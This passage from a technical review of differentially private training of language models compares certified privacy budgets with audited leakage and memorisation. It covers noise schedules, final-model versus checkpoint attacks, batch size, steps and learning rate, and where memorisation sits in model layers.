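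This link is weaker in real models because they have many weights. Noise damage depends on the total noise across all directions, while a record's leakage depends on the noise along its own gradient. If later updates shrink earlier contributions in most directions but not in that one, the most accurate schedule need not be the one that leaks most about that record. Treating the factors as fixed is also a simplification, as it was for the square-root law.

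### Why non-convex training has no general bonus

A neural network might lose information about early updates, as the toy model does, or preserve it. In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss function under which the final model reveals as much as all the updates together. The model has a single weight. Its low-order digits hold the latest noisy value, and its high-order digits hold a running total of the evidence that a certain record is in the data. The loss is designed so that each gradient step calculates how strongly the latest value suggests the record's presence, adds the result to the total and erases the value.

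Clipping would prevent any one record from making such a large change, so the many other records in the batch each supply a small part of it. At the end, the attacker reads the total from the final weight. Annamalai tested this with 10,000 training runs per estimate, half with the record and half without. The sampling rate was 0.1 over 100 steps or 0.01 over 1,024 steps. The attacks on the final model gave estimates of ε that matched the stated budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 10. No theorem can therefore promise extra privacy for the final model under every loss function. It is an open question whether the losses used to train language models can preserve information like this.

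This result is compatible with two others that show privacy loss levelling off without convexity. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (Asoodeh and Diaz, 2023) proves this for DP-SGD when the program keeps the weights inside a bounded region. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proves a similar result for losses whose gradients don't change too abruptly. In a bounded region, noise always gives two runs some chance of reaching the same weights, after which their histories no longer matter. Annamalai's weight needs room for its large digits, so a small region would rule out the construction.

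In a large region, that chance can be negligible. If the region is ten times as wide as the noise's standard deviation, two bell curves centred at opposite ends overlap by less than one part in a million. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) consider the bounded region, or the strong weight decay that can replace it, unrealistic for large neural networks.

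Cebere and colleagues instead measured how much an attacker could learn from ordinary networks. Their audit inserts artificial gradients rather than a record. The attacker chooses the sequence of gradients before training, each of the full length C and concentrated in the same single weight. The training program adds them to the real gradients, and the attacker later checks how far that weight has moved. This covers the worst that any record could do, although possibly no real record would produce such gradients.

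The experiments used two image networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the artificial gradient entered all 250 steps, the attack on the final model reached the limit set by standard accounting, as the toy model predicts for equal weights and constant noise. Each image network has so many parameters that the real gradients barely affect any single one. On a network with only 68 parameters, picking one at random was not enough. The attacker had to simulate training and choose the parameter that moved least, which brought the audit close to the limit again.

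The result changed when the gradient entered only some steps. The team lengthened training to 1,250 steps with the gradient in every fifth step, or to 6,250 steps with it in every 25th. The gradient still entered 250 times, and the certified ε did not change. The attack now fell short of the limit, and by more in the longer run. In the toy model with equal weights, μ_final would drop to 45 per cent of the certified μ in the shorter run and 20 per cent in the longer one, because the noise from the other steps also accumulates.

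A better attack might have closed this gap, so the team also designed the loss. They inserted the artificial gradient only at the first of 25 steps, and every later update depended on which side of a threshold the weight then lay. When batches were large relative to the noise, the final model revealed as much as the first step alone, so the noise in the other 24 steps added no privacy. With small batches, the leakage fell as the number of steps grew but levelled off above zero, whereas it would have kept falling towards zero if the later gradients had been constant.

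The designed loss preserved the secret best with large batches, which private training normally uses. But the design requires every other record in the batch to move the model in whichever direction best preserves the secret, and Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that one real record could influence the others so well. A fine-tuned model probably leaks more than the audit found on ordinary networks and less than the worst case, but privacy accounting has to be based on the worst case.

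### Estimates of what the final model leaks

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose an estimate for this middle ground. They calculate the privacy loss of the final model as if the loss function were linear, so that each record's gradient never changes. If the program includes a record in each of T batches with probability p, the final model contains the sum of a random number of identical contributions and all the noise. In units of the clipping norm, the attacker has to tell apart

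Binomial(T, p) + N(0, Tσ²) and N(0, Tσ²),

where N(0, Tσ²) is Gaussian noise with variance Tσ². The resulting ε is exact for linear losses and a heuristic for everything else.

When every batch contains every record, this ε equals the standard one, so hiding the updates makes no difference. With random batches the two differ, and the gap is largest when σ is small. Over many steps, the heuristic gives μ of about p√T/σ, while the approximate formula for visible updates gives p√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). The second value is about 7 per cent higher than the first at σ = 2, and 3.7 times as high at σ = 0.5. An attacker who sees every update can spot the few low-noise steps that used the record, but in the final model the noise from all the other steps hides their effect.

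To test the estimate on a language model, the team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 for two epochs on PersonaChat, a set of written conversations. The canaries were tokens that never occur in PersonaChat, and the attack measured how much the model's stored vectors for those tokens had changed. The team trained 128 models with and without the canaries, then calculated the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success.

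| Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

The standard ε more than triples from the largest batch to the smallest, while the audited leakage and the perplexity hardly change. Steinke and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 classifiers, where the standard ε ranged from 8 to 14 and the audited ε from 1.6 to 1.8. They conclude that large batches may matter less for the privacy of the final model than standard accounting suggests.

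The audited values are only lower bounds. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how to design the best canaries for language models, so a stronger attack might get closer to the heuristic. In an artificial test where all other gradients were zero, attacks using 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without came close to the heuristic, except when there were very few steps.

The heuristic can also underestimate ε. Steinke and colleagues give an example with three steps, p = 0.1 and σ = 1, in which a penalty on large weights halves the existing weight at each step. The true ε is 2.274, while the linear calculation gives 2.222. Across a wide range of similar settings, the error was at most about 3 per cent. The heuristic fails completely in more contrived examples. In one, the other records in the dataset copy the outcome of each step into a separate weight of the final model, and the audit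 reaches the standard ε. The heuristic is therefore useful for comparing planned runs, but a company can't offer it as a guarantee.

For an uneven schedule, the linear calculation requires each step's σ_t, and also the weights w_t if training shrinks earlier updates. With random batches and many steps, the result is approximately p times the μ_final of the toy model. Standard accounting adds extra privacy loss for uneven noise in random batches, but this formula does not. A schedule that needs more noise to stay within its certified budget may therefore give better protection in the final model than one that doesn't.

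### Lowering measured leakage at the same budget

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, treat reducing the leakage found by audits as a goal in its own right. Their method removes unusual records during training. After each epoch, it ranks the records in each class by a score, usually the largest single entry in the record's gradient, and drops the top few for the rest of the run. A dropped record contributes only to the early part of training, so all the noise added later helps to hide its influence.

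The method should not change the certified ε, because each score depends only on the record itself and the current private model. If two datasets differ by one record and the program removes the five highest-scoring records from each, the remaining datasets still differ by at most one record. The proof requires the filter to use only the data and the noisy models. However, the published algorithm scores a record only when a batch includes it, so the filter also depends on which batches were secretly drawn at random, which the proof doesn't cover. Rescoring every record before each round of removals would remove this dependence.

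The experiments used image classifiers and models trained on shopping records, not language models. For each audit, the team trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without, and attacked only the final model. The table gives the audited ε for models with a stated ε of 10.

| Canary | CIFAR-10, DP-SGD | CIFAR-10, filtered | MNIST, DP-SGD | MNIST, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
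| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image in the direction where the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in these runs, even though the program dropped 8 to 10 per cent of the training images. On the shopping data at ε = 10, accuracy fell from 87.7 to 83.1 per cent. The audited ε rose slightly in a few other settings, most of which had little leakage to begin with. Modi and colleagues attribute this rise to the limited number of models.

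A model with an audited ε of zero can still leak training data. The filter removes unusual records, and testers make canaries unusual so that they are easy to detect, so these canaries are what the filter catches best. A record with ordinary gradients stays in training until the end. Modi and colleagues also warn that the filter can affect small groups more than others, because their records look unusual too. Their results still show that audited leakage can change a great deal while the stated budget stays the same.

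### Forgetting of early records

If training shrinks earlier contributions, records used early should leak less than those used late. Ye and Shokri's formula quantifies this for strongly convex losses. In their main example, each epoch goes through 50 records in the same 25 batches of two. After one epoch, the bound on Rényi privacy loss for a record in the first batch is about 2 per cent of the bound for one in the last. After many epochs, the bounds level off, and the bound for the last batch is about six times that for the first. Hiding the updates also lowers the bound for a record in the last batch. That bound never exceeds 1.2 times the privacy loss from a single visible step, while standard accounting adds the full loss from a step in every epoch.

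Language models behave similarly in at least one experiment. In the canary tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues described earlier, canaries that appeared late in training left a much stronger trace than those that appeared early. Those runs used no noise, so later updates alone made the model partly forget the early canaries.

If the order of the records is fixed and the schedule adds less noise at the end, the records in the late steps get the least noise, and the model has the least time to forget them. Shuffling the data before each epoch spreads this risk across records, though chance can still put a record near the end of the last epoch. Placing the most sensitive records first would protect them further in the convex setting of Feldman and colleagues, but the privacy loss calculated by a standard accountant would be no lower.

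One proposed method of machine unlearning continues noisy training without the deleted record until its influence fades. Cebere and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee complete deletion from a neural network, because the leakage levelled off above zero under a loss function they designed.

### Attacks that use several released versions

Hiding the updates protects less if the attacker also has an earlier version of the model. In the four-step toy model with even noise and weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the final version alone gives μ = 0.85. If the company also released the version after step 2, the attacker can separate the first two steps from the last two, and μ rises to 0.97, close to the certified value of 1. Under the square-root schedule, the extra version doesn't raise μ, which is already 1 for the final model alone.

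Companies often release several versions of a model, for example by updating it every month with new data. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) studies an attacker who has every version and knows in which update a record may have entered. It begins with a simple case in which each release is the average of all the data so far. The best attack then uses only the releases just before and just after the record would have entered, because together they reveal the average of the new batch. Its success doesn't depend on how many versions follow.

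The final release dilutes the record with other people's data. After ten updates of equal size, the record stands out from the natural variation in the final average only about a third as much as it does in its own batch. The average contains no added noise, so an attacker with the right two versions can undo this dilution.

For models trained with DP-SGD, the attack compares the change in the weights between two versions with the gradient of the target record. Michel and colleagues tested it on a simple classifier of clothing images. As the number of versions grew, it was the only attack they tried that still proved any leakage. Attacks that used only the model's loss on the record gave weaker results. The audit's strength also depended heavily on when the record was inserted, so testing a single insertion time could miss much of the leakage.

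The stated (ε, δ) already covers every checkpoint from a single training run, so publishing them doesn't break it, but doing so gives up some or all of the extra protection that the final model alone might have had. A monthly update that trains on the old records again, however, adds new noisy steps, and their privacy loss must count toward the total budget.

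## Memorisation measured at the same privacy budget

In theory, two models with the same ε and δ can reveal different amounts about their training data. Hu and colleagues measured how much language models differ in practice by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on the same data many times, changing the batch size b, the number of steps T and the learning rate η. For each combination, they chose a constant noise level that met the same (ε, δ), then tested what the finished model had memorised. At ε = 8, some Llama-2-7b models gave the right genre for more than 80 per cent of the invented authors tested, while others had memorised little about them.

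### Many configurations, one budget

The main experiments used LoRA and budgets of ε = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The clipping norm stayed fixed, because changing it within the usual range made little difference.

| Model | Training data | Records | Combinations of b, T and η | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Enron emails | 33,508 | 23 | 4 |
| GPT-2 large | Enron emails | 33,508 | 15 | 3 |
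| Llama-2-7b | Author profiles (TOFU) | 3,600 | 60 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7b | TOFU with one paraphrase of each record | 7,200 | 60 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7b | TOFU with three paraphrases of each record | 14,400 | 75 | 3 |

For Llama-2-7b, the team tried every combination on a grid of 16 to 256 steps, batches of 256 to 2,048 records (4,096 for the largest dataset) and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.002. GPT-2 needed far more computation, so they looked for one good combination and then mostly varied one setting at a time from there.

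A model that learns nothing also memorises nothing, so the team compared only models that achieved at least 90 per cent of the best model's improvement in test loss. For example, if the loss was 4.0 before fine-tuning and 3.0 for the best model, a model needed a loss of 3.1 or less to be included.

The team chose secrets that a model could easily memorise. From 69 frequent strings in the Enron emails, they chose 13 that GPT-2 large reproduced after training without noise but not before. Three are signatures with phone numbers, and the other ten are names in forwarding lines and address lists. For TOFU, they chose 52 authors whose genre three Llama models all gave correctly after training without noise. The Enron scores average the adversarial compression ratio or verbatim completion rate over these secrets, and the TOFU scores average the attribute-inference rate.

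The next table gives the standard deviation of the average compression ratio, first between combinations of settings and then between repeated runs of the same combination.

| ε | GPT-2 small, between settings | GPT-2 small, between runs | GPT-2 large, between settings | GPT-2 large, between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
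| 8 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

At ε = 1, the settings affected GPT-2 small's memorisation no more than chance did. At larger budgets, they mattered about twice as much. The spread in memorisation scores also grew with model size and with the number of paraphrases of each secret. Between ε = 1 and ε = 8, the GPT-2 small models' memorisation scores spread out while the models moved slightly closer together in both their weights and their predictions on test emails, so the wider spread was not caused by the models becoming less alike in general.

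These results don't contradict the guarantee, which is very weak for secrets that appear in 24 to 925 emails each. But ε alone can't establish that a model memorises little. If a company tests a model at ε = 8 and finds its memorisation acceptable, it can't assume that a model trained with other settings at ε = 4 memorises less.

### Steps, batch size and learning rate

To separate the effects of the three settings, Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's memorisation score from the logarithms of b, T and η. They used 92 GPT-2 small models at ε = 4 and 114 Llama-2-7b models at ε = 16. The table's effects of doubling each setting assume natural logarithms, the default in their statistical software.

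| Setting | GPT-2 small: coefficient | Effect of doubling | Llama-2-7b: coefficient | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | +0.09 | 0.029 | +0.020 |
| Steps | 0.37 | +0.26 | 0.048 | +0.033 |
| Learning rate | 0.51 | +0.35 | 0.068 | +0.047 |

The GPT-2 scores are compression ratios and the Llama scores are success rates between 0 and 1, so only the order of the coefficients is comparable. The order is the same for both models, and each coefficient is statistically significant. For GPT-2, the order also held when the team scored each model by its most memorised secret instead of the average.

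Larger batches are associated with more memorisation when the number of steps is fixed, but with less when total computation (batch size b times steps T) is fixed. Doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps lowers the predicted compression ratio by about 0.17, because fewer steps lower it more than larger batches raise it. A second regression, on total computation and learning rate, gave coefficients of 0.22 and 0.53 for GPT-2. Doubling the computation and halving the learning rate therefore lowers the predicted ratio by about 0.21. Direct comparisons between GPT-2 models at ε = 8 agreed with these predictions.

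A rough calculation of how far one email can push the weights gives a similar order. With n records in total, an email enters a batch with probability b/n, and the update divides its gradient by b. If its clipped gradient always has length C and points the same way, its expected total push over the run is

T · (b/n) · ηC/b = ηTC/n.

The push doubles if either the learning rate or the number of steps doubles, but it does not depend on the batch size. Batch size also had the smallest effect in the regressions, though it was not zero. The calculation ignores how gradients change during training and how Adam, which the team used in some experiments, rescales updates.

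More steps at the same ε require more noise per step, but often only a little more. In a simulated example by Hu and colleagues with 180,000 emails and batches of 4,096, ε = 4 required a noise multiplier of 0.80 for 150 steps and 1.43 for 2,000 steps. The longer run would use each email about 13 times as often, with less than twice the noise per step.

The experiments by Kapelinski and Kreutz described earlier also suggest that the number of updates matters a great deal, because reducing it alone lowered exposure about as much as large batches did. When they lowered ε from 8 to 2 at about 300 updates, which raised the noise multiplier from 0.55 to 0.89, exposure did not change significantly. However, they varied the number of updates only in runs without noise, so they did not measure how the number of updates affects exposure at a fixed ε.

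The standard advice for private training is to use large batches, many steps and a learning rate that rises with the batch size, because these improve predictions at a given ε. According to Hu and colleagues, the same choices tend to increase memorisation.

### A rule for choosing settings

The team turned the regression results into a rule for choosing among models that have the same (ε, δ) and are all useful enough:

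1. Among combinations with the same b · T · η, keep those with the lowest learning rate.
2. Among those that also have the same b · T, keep the one with the largest batch.
3. Drop any combination if another one has no setting higher and at least one lower.
4. If several remain, choose the one with the worst test loss.

Suppose three Llama runs have the following settings, with the same product of all three:

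| Run | Batch size | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 | 64 | 0.001 |
| B | 1,024 | 128 | 0.0005 |
| C | 2,048 | 64 | 0.0005 |

The rule drops A for its higher learning rate and then B for its smaller batch, which leaves C.

To test the rule, the team varied the minimum usefulness they required and compared the chosen model's memorisation score with the lowest score available. In almost every setting, the rule came closer to the lowest score than choosing either the most useful model or the least useful acceptable one. On the TOFU data, the chosen model's score was often close to the lowest. The comparisons behind the rule were also much better than guessing at predicting which of two models memorised less. The exception was verbatim completion by GPT-2 small at ε = 1, where nearly every score was zero, so there was almost no difference to predict.

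The comparisons held for budgets, models and dataset variants that the regressions had not used, but all the tests used the same two families of data. The rule also requires each candidate's test loss, so a company would still have to train the candidates or estimate their usefulness another way.

### Two explanations and an audit

Hu and colleagues propose two explanations. The finished models may differ in their true privacy loss, because standard accounting covers every update and the final model alone may reveal less. Or the models' privacy profiles may cross at the (ε, δ) pair they share and differ elsewhere.

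Crossing profiles can't explain the effect of the learning rate, which had the largest coefficient. The learning rate doesn't enter the accountant's calculation, so changing it leaves the whole profile unchanged. But the learning rate can change what the final model reveals, because it affects how much later updates shrink or enlarge the effects of earlier ones.

To test the first explanation, the team used a method by Panda and colleagues to audit fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small models. The team added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and planted canaries containing those tokens in the training data. They then compared the model's loss on these canaries with its loss on similar ones left out of training, and converted the difference into a lower bound on ε. They left LoRA models out of this test because the audit often failed to give an informative bound for them.

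The audited ε varied between the seven combinations of settings, as the explanation predicts, but it correlated only weakly with memorisation. At a stated ε of 8, its rank correlation was −0.13 with the average compression ratio and −0.29 with the compression ratio of the most memorised secret. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models identically.

The audit tracked the model's general performance much better. The audited ε had a rank correlation of −0.71 with test loss, so models that predicted new emails well tended to have a higher audited ε. Both memorisation scores rose each time the learning rate increased, from 0.0005 to 0.001 and then to 0.003, but the audited ε fell at the last increase, when test loss also got worse.

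This result doesn't rule out the first explanation, because the audit gives only a lower bound, which may lie far below the true privacy loss. Seven combinations are also too few to exclude a moderate correlation. Hu and colleagues point out that the mismatch could come from a weak audit or from a real difference between privacy loss and memorisation.

A toy example shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose a model writes the correct next digit of a phone number only if that digit outscores the one that initially scores highest, which starts 5 points ahead. Training on the email adds 2 points to the correct digit's score, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The model then writes the correct digit in about 0.1 per cent of runs. If doubling the learning rate doubles both the added points and the noise, it does so in 31 per cent of runs.

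The email shifts the score by two standard deviations in both cases, so a membership test on that score is equally accurate. The privacy guarantee is also the same. Without the email, the correct digit wins in 0.6 per cent of runs at the higher learning rate, compared with fewer than one in a million at the lower one. The same guarantee therefore allows a higher chance of the correct digit winning when the email is included.

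Other audits give mixed evidence on the learning rate. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), which presents a method for auditing privacy from a single training run, reports that the learning rate had no substantial effect on the estimates of three auditing methods at a stated ε of 8. This would be expected if the learning rate scales the signal and the noise equally. But *Beyond Membership* (2025) found that the learning rate affected audits that plant canary records in the training data, as did the number of steps when the total budget and the sampling rate were held constant. Neither result concerns the extraction of secrets.

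Even in models trained without noise, membership scores poorly predict which secrets can be extracted. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models. They measured how well three scores separated the secrets a model reproduced from those it did not. Over all runs without noise, the AUC was 0.69 for both the model's loss and exposure, and 0.54 for a recent membership attack, where 0.5 is guessing. In separate experiments, the same attack told members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96 on several models. A company that wants to know whether its model reproduces phone numbers therefore needs to test that directly.

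### Limits of the study

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama-2 from 2023, and current models may respond differently to the same settings. The secrets were also designed to be easy to memorise, which makes differences between models easier to detect. But the scores don't measure how readily a model memorises a typical phone number that appears in one email.

The regressions are correlational. The team chose the settings, but the GPT-2 combinations cluster around one good configuration, and the 90 per cent rule can remove models because of what they learned. The 92 GPT-2 models come from only 23 combinations, and treating repeated runs of the same combination as separate evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. Hu and colleagues describe the regressions as exploratory.

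The stated budgets may also be slightly wrong, because the team shuffled the data into batches but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. They argue that this matters little for their comparison because they treated every model the same way. However, the error can depend on the batch size and the number of steps. With 3,600 records and batches of 2,048, for instance, a pass through the data has fewer than two batches. Two runs with a stated ε of 8 could therefore have somewhat different true budgets. The error can't explain the effect of the learning rate, since it is the same for runs that differ only in learning rate.

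The stated ε covers a single training run. A company that trains 60 models on private data and releases the best one has also used the data to choose the model, which adds to the privacy loss. Like many other researchers, the team did not count this additional loss.

### Newer models

No one appears to have directly replicated the study on newer models. The original required more than 5,000 hours of training on high-end processors, and testing took about as long.

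The closest recent experiment had a different result, but it used a single group of settings. Noor and colleagues repeated their planted secrets between 1 and 50 times and fine-tuned each model for three epochs with LoRA. The table gives the percentage of secrets that appeared in the model's most likely answer when the prompt contained the text that came before the secret.

| Model | No privacy, 10 copies | No privacy, 50 copies | ε = 5, 50 copies |
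|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1 | 98 (in a separate test) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Near 0 | 61.7 | 0 |
| VaultGemma 1B | Below 6.3 | 45.8 | 0 |

When trained without privacy, the fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, reproduced 64.4 per cent of the secrets with 10 copies and 94.7 per cent with 20. At ε = 5 it reproduced none. There were no successful extractions at ε = 5 in 9,600 attempts, which covered all four models and every number of copies, with three runs each. Sampling ten answers for each secret also extracted none, and the team found none at ε = 3 or ε = 8. For a secret with 50 copies, the privacy guarantee allows almost any amount of leakage, so the measured leakage was again far below the limit.

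These models may have memorised little because they learned little. The learning rate was 0.00001, 50 to 200 times lower than in the Llama-2 experiments of Hu and colleagues. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33 per cent, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.7 per cent with clipping alone to 47.4 per cent at ε = 5, and VaultGemma's fell from 63.9 to 32.4 per cent. Some of these models might not have passed the 90 per cent rule. The results therefore don't contradict the earlier study, but they show that large differences in memorisation at the same ε don't appear under all settings.

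### Changing only the noise schedule

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have held ε, the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate fixed, varied only the noise schedule, and measured the extraction of personal data. Biccari and Song varied only the schedule, but they measured how close the final weights were to those of a run without noise. ANADP's exposure test compared ways of dividing noise among weights, but did not separately test the timing of the noise.

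RLDP comes closest to testing how the noise schedule affects memorisation at the same privacy budget. Khadangi and colleagues compared changing noise with constant noise at the same stated ε, batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, and tested whether the models had memorised canaries. But RLDP also changed the clipping norms, and its stated ε is unreliable. Under every method, they found almost no overlap with the canaries beyond single characters, so the test could not have revealed an effect of the schedule.

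The results with constant noise can't fill this gap, because changing the number of steps has more than one effect. Doubling the steps from 250 to 500 at the same ε means adding more noise at each step, but also using each email twice as often, which by the rough calculation above doubles the email's total push on the weights. An uneven schedule with 500 steps keeps that push the same as a constant schedule with 500 steps and changes only how the noise is distributed across the steps.

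The two changes are related, since a 250-step run is like a 500-step run that spends none of its budget on the first 250 steps and skips those updates. A milder uneven schedule, however, still includes all 500 updates. Moving noise from late steps to early ones may have little effect if memorisation rises with the number of steps mainly because the model has more chances to learn the secret. It could have a large effect if the noise left in the final weights matters more. The regressions can't distinguish these possibilities, because the noise was constant within each run and its level depended on b, T and ε.

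The study shows that two schedules with the same (ε, δ) cannot be assumed to produce equal memorisation. It also shows that a fair test should compare the models' usefulness as well as their memorisation, because a schedule that lets the model learn more could increase memorisation for that reason alone. Adam complicates the comparison further because it scales its updates by the size of recent noisy gradients. A change in the noise can therefore act partly like a change in the learning rate, which has the largest coefficient in both regressions.

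The test would also need many runs. For GPT-2 small at ε = 4, the average compression ratio had a standard deviation of 0.16 across repeated runs with the same settings. With four runs per schedule, a difference between two schedules would have a standard error of about 0.11. A difference of 0.26, the effect of doubling the number of steps, would barely be detectable. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with similar confidence would take about 27 runs of each schedule.

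## Which layers memorise, and what freezing layers does

If a language model stored phone numbers mainly in a few layers, a designer could add more noise to those layers and less to the others within the same privacy budget. LM-DP-SGD applies this idea, using attacks on a public model to choose which layers to protect more. The approach works only if memorised text is stored in particular layers, and if adding noise to them during training doesn't just cause the model to store the text elsewhere. Most of the evidence is about the first condition, and it comes from models trained without noise.

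### Searching trained models for memorised data

Early work on image classifiers suggested that memorisation happens in the last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, 2023) tested this by giving 10 per cent of the training images a random wrong label, which a network can reproduce only by memorising the image. After training, they reset one layer to its starting values, froze the rest and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images the wrong labels it had learned. The retraining had not included those images, so the other layers held enough information to produce the labels.

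The test works only when the wrong labels remain. If they disappear, the layer may have held them, or retraining may have found different weights that don't fit the rest of the network.

Maini and colleagues also switched off neurons one at a time until the prediction for an image changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the neurons were scattered over many layers. The team could also choose in advance where memorisation would happen by reserving some neurons in each layer for particular images and using them only when training on those images. Switching off the reserved neurons afterwards cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Training can therefore influence where memorisation happens, but this method controls which neurons each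 record can use, whereas noise in a layer affects all records alike.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) similarly searched GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. They tested 13,450 paragraphs from its pre-training data, and for 442 of them the model reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. Many layers were involved, but gradients were concentrated in lower layers for memorised paragraphs than for others. One component in a low layer focused on rare words in the prompt. Changing a single word in the prompt could disrupt the model's recall. In one paragraph, replacing "email" about 20 tokens before the continuation reduced the number of correct tokens by 45.

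The team then tried to erase memorised paragraphs by adjusting only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the largest gradients for that task. After ten updates, this removed more of the memorised text than adjusting every weight did, and it disturbed other text less. Adjusting a random 0.1 per cent did not work.

Newer work on larger models also links the lower layers to memorisation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For 128 texts per model, it estimated how much each layer and each source of training updates changed the model's loss on the text. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. Changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in those layers, removed memorised text from the final model.

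Their results also suggest why some texts need more repetition than others to be memorised. In the one-billion-parameter model, updates from other training data repeatedly weakened the memorisation of texts that occur more than five times in the data, so the model had to keep relearning them. On average, these updates had little effect on memorised texts that occur five times or fewer.

Other studies link memorisation to the upper layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes an experiment in which switching off attention blocks in the highest layers reduced verbatim memorisation while preserving performance, and argues that the relevant layers depend on the form of memorisation. Research on factual knowledge is similarly divided. According to *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), methods for editing facts mostly select early and middle layers, while searches for individual "knowledge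 neurons" mostly find them in the top layers of BERT, an early language model.

These findings may describe different parts of the same process. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers prepare exact recall and later layers turn it into output. It found that the next token's probability rises sharply in late layers whether or not the model has memorised the text. Activity in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores anything.

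### Why a location does not show where to add noise

A layer can reveal that a record was in the training data without storing the record itself. Its output includes information passed on by earlier layers, so an attack that succeeds on a late layer may be detecting something an early layer learned. In the LM-DP-SGD experiments, attacks on DP-SGD models worked best on the last tested layer, but this doesn't show that that layer did the memorising.

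Editing a layer can also stop a model from outputting a secret that other layers still store. If an early layer helps retrieve a phone number and a late layer turns it into digits, disabling either one stops the model from outputting the number. Disabling only the late layer leaves the early layer's weights unchanged, and further training might make the number accessible again.

Knowing where a finished model stores a secret doesn't predict what would have happened if that layer had been noisy or frozen during training. Suppose a model writes the correct digit once the digit's score reaches 10, and two layers contribute to that score. After ordinary training, each layer might contribute 5, so deleting the lower layer's contribution would stop the model from writing the digit. But if the lower layer is frozen from the start, the score stays too low until the upper layer supplies all 10, and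 the training loss keeps pushing the upper layer to do so.

Heavy noise in the lower layer could have a similar effect. Clipping and noise in the upper layer may keep that layer from fully learning the secret, but how much it learns depends on the whole training run, not just on where an ordinary model stores the secret.

Training only the last layer tests whether a model can memorise without changing its lower layers. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) cites an earlier study in which this led to more memorisation than training the whole model. The lower layers, which Stoehr's and Eichin's teams found important, were frozen, but they still processed each text and gave the last layer features from which it could learn the record.

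### Freezing as the extreme split

Freezing a layer is the most uneven way to divide a privacy budget across layers, because the whole budget goes to the layers that train. The program releases no gradient for a frozen layer, so in the joint-release rule its clipping norm is zero and it adds nothing to μ. The layer needs no noise, and its weights reveal nothing about the fine-tuning data. As with any split, the designer has to choose the frozen layers without using the private data, or count the choice against the privacy budget, as DP-SelFT does.

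Freezing layers does not lower ε by itself. With a single clip, one record can move the gradient sum by up to C however many weights are trained, so the same noise multiplier gives the same guarantee. But freezing reduces the total noise, as it did when Ke and colleagues trained only the output head. The noise vector's typical length is σC√d for d trained weights, so reducing d from a billion to a million makes it about 32 times shorter, while a record's gradient can still have length C. Each update may therefore be more accurate, which could help the model learn a secret as well as the task.

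Freezing can also make a record easier to detect in the layers that still train. In the toy example, clipping shortens the first email's gradient from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8). With σ = 0.5, the email shifts the upper weight by 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. If the program freezes the lower weight, only the upper component of the gradient remains, and clipping reduces it from 4 to 1. The shift in the upper weight then rises to 2 standard deviations, because the email's full permitted influence now falls on that weight.

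Freezing a layer also doesn't remove what it memorised before fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi et al., 2026) tested Pythia 1B on 505 sequences it had memorised from its pre-training data. After private fine-tuning, the model often still reproduced more than 460 of them, whether fine-tuning had updated all its weights, only the last layer or LoRA matrices. The privacy guarantee applies to the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't cover these sequences.

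### Fine-tuning methods under equal budgets

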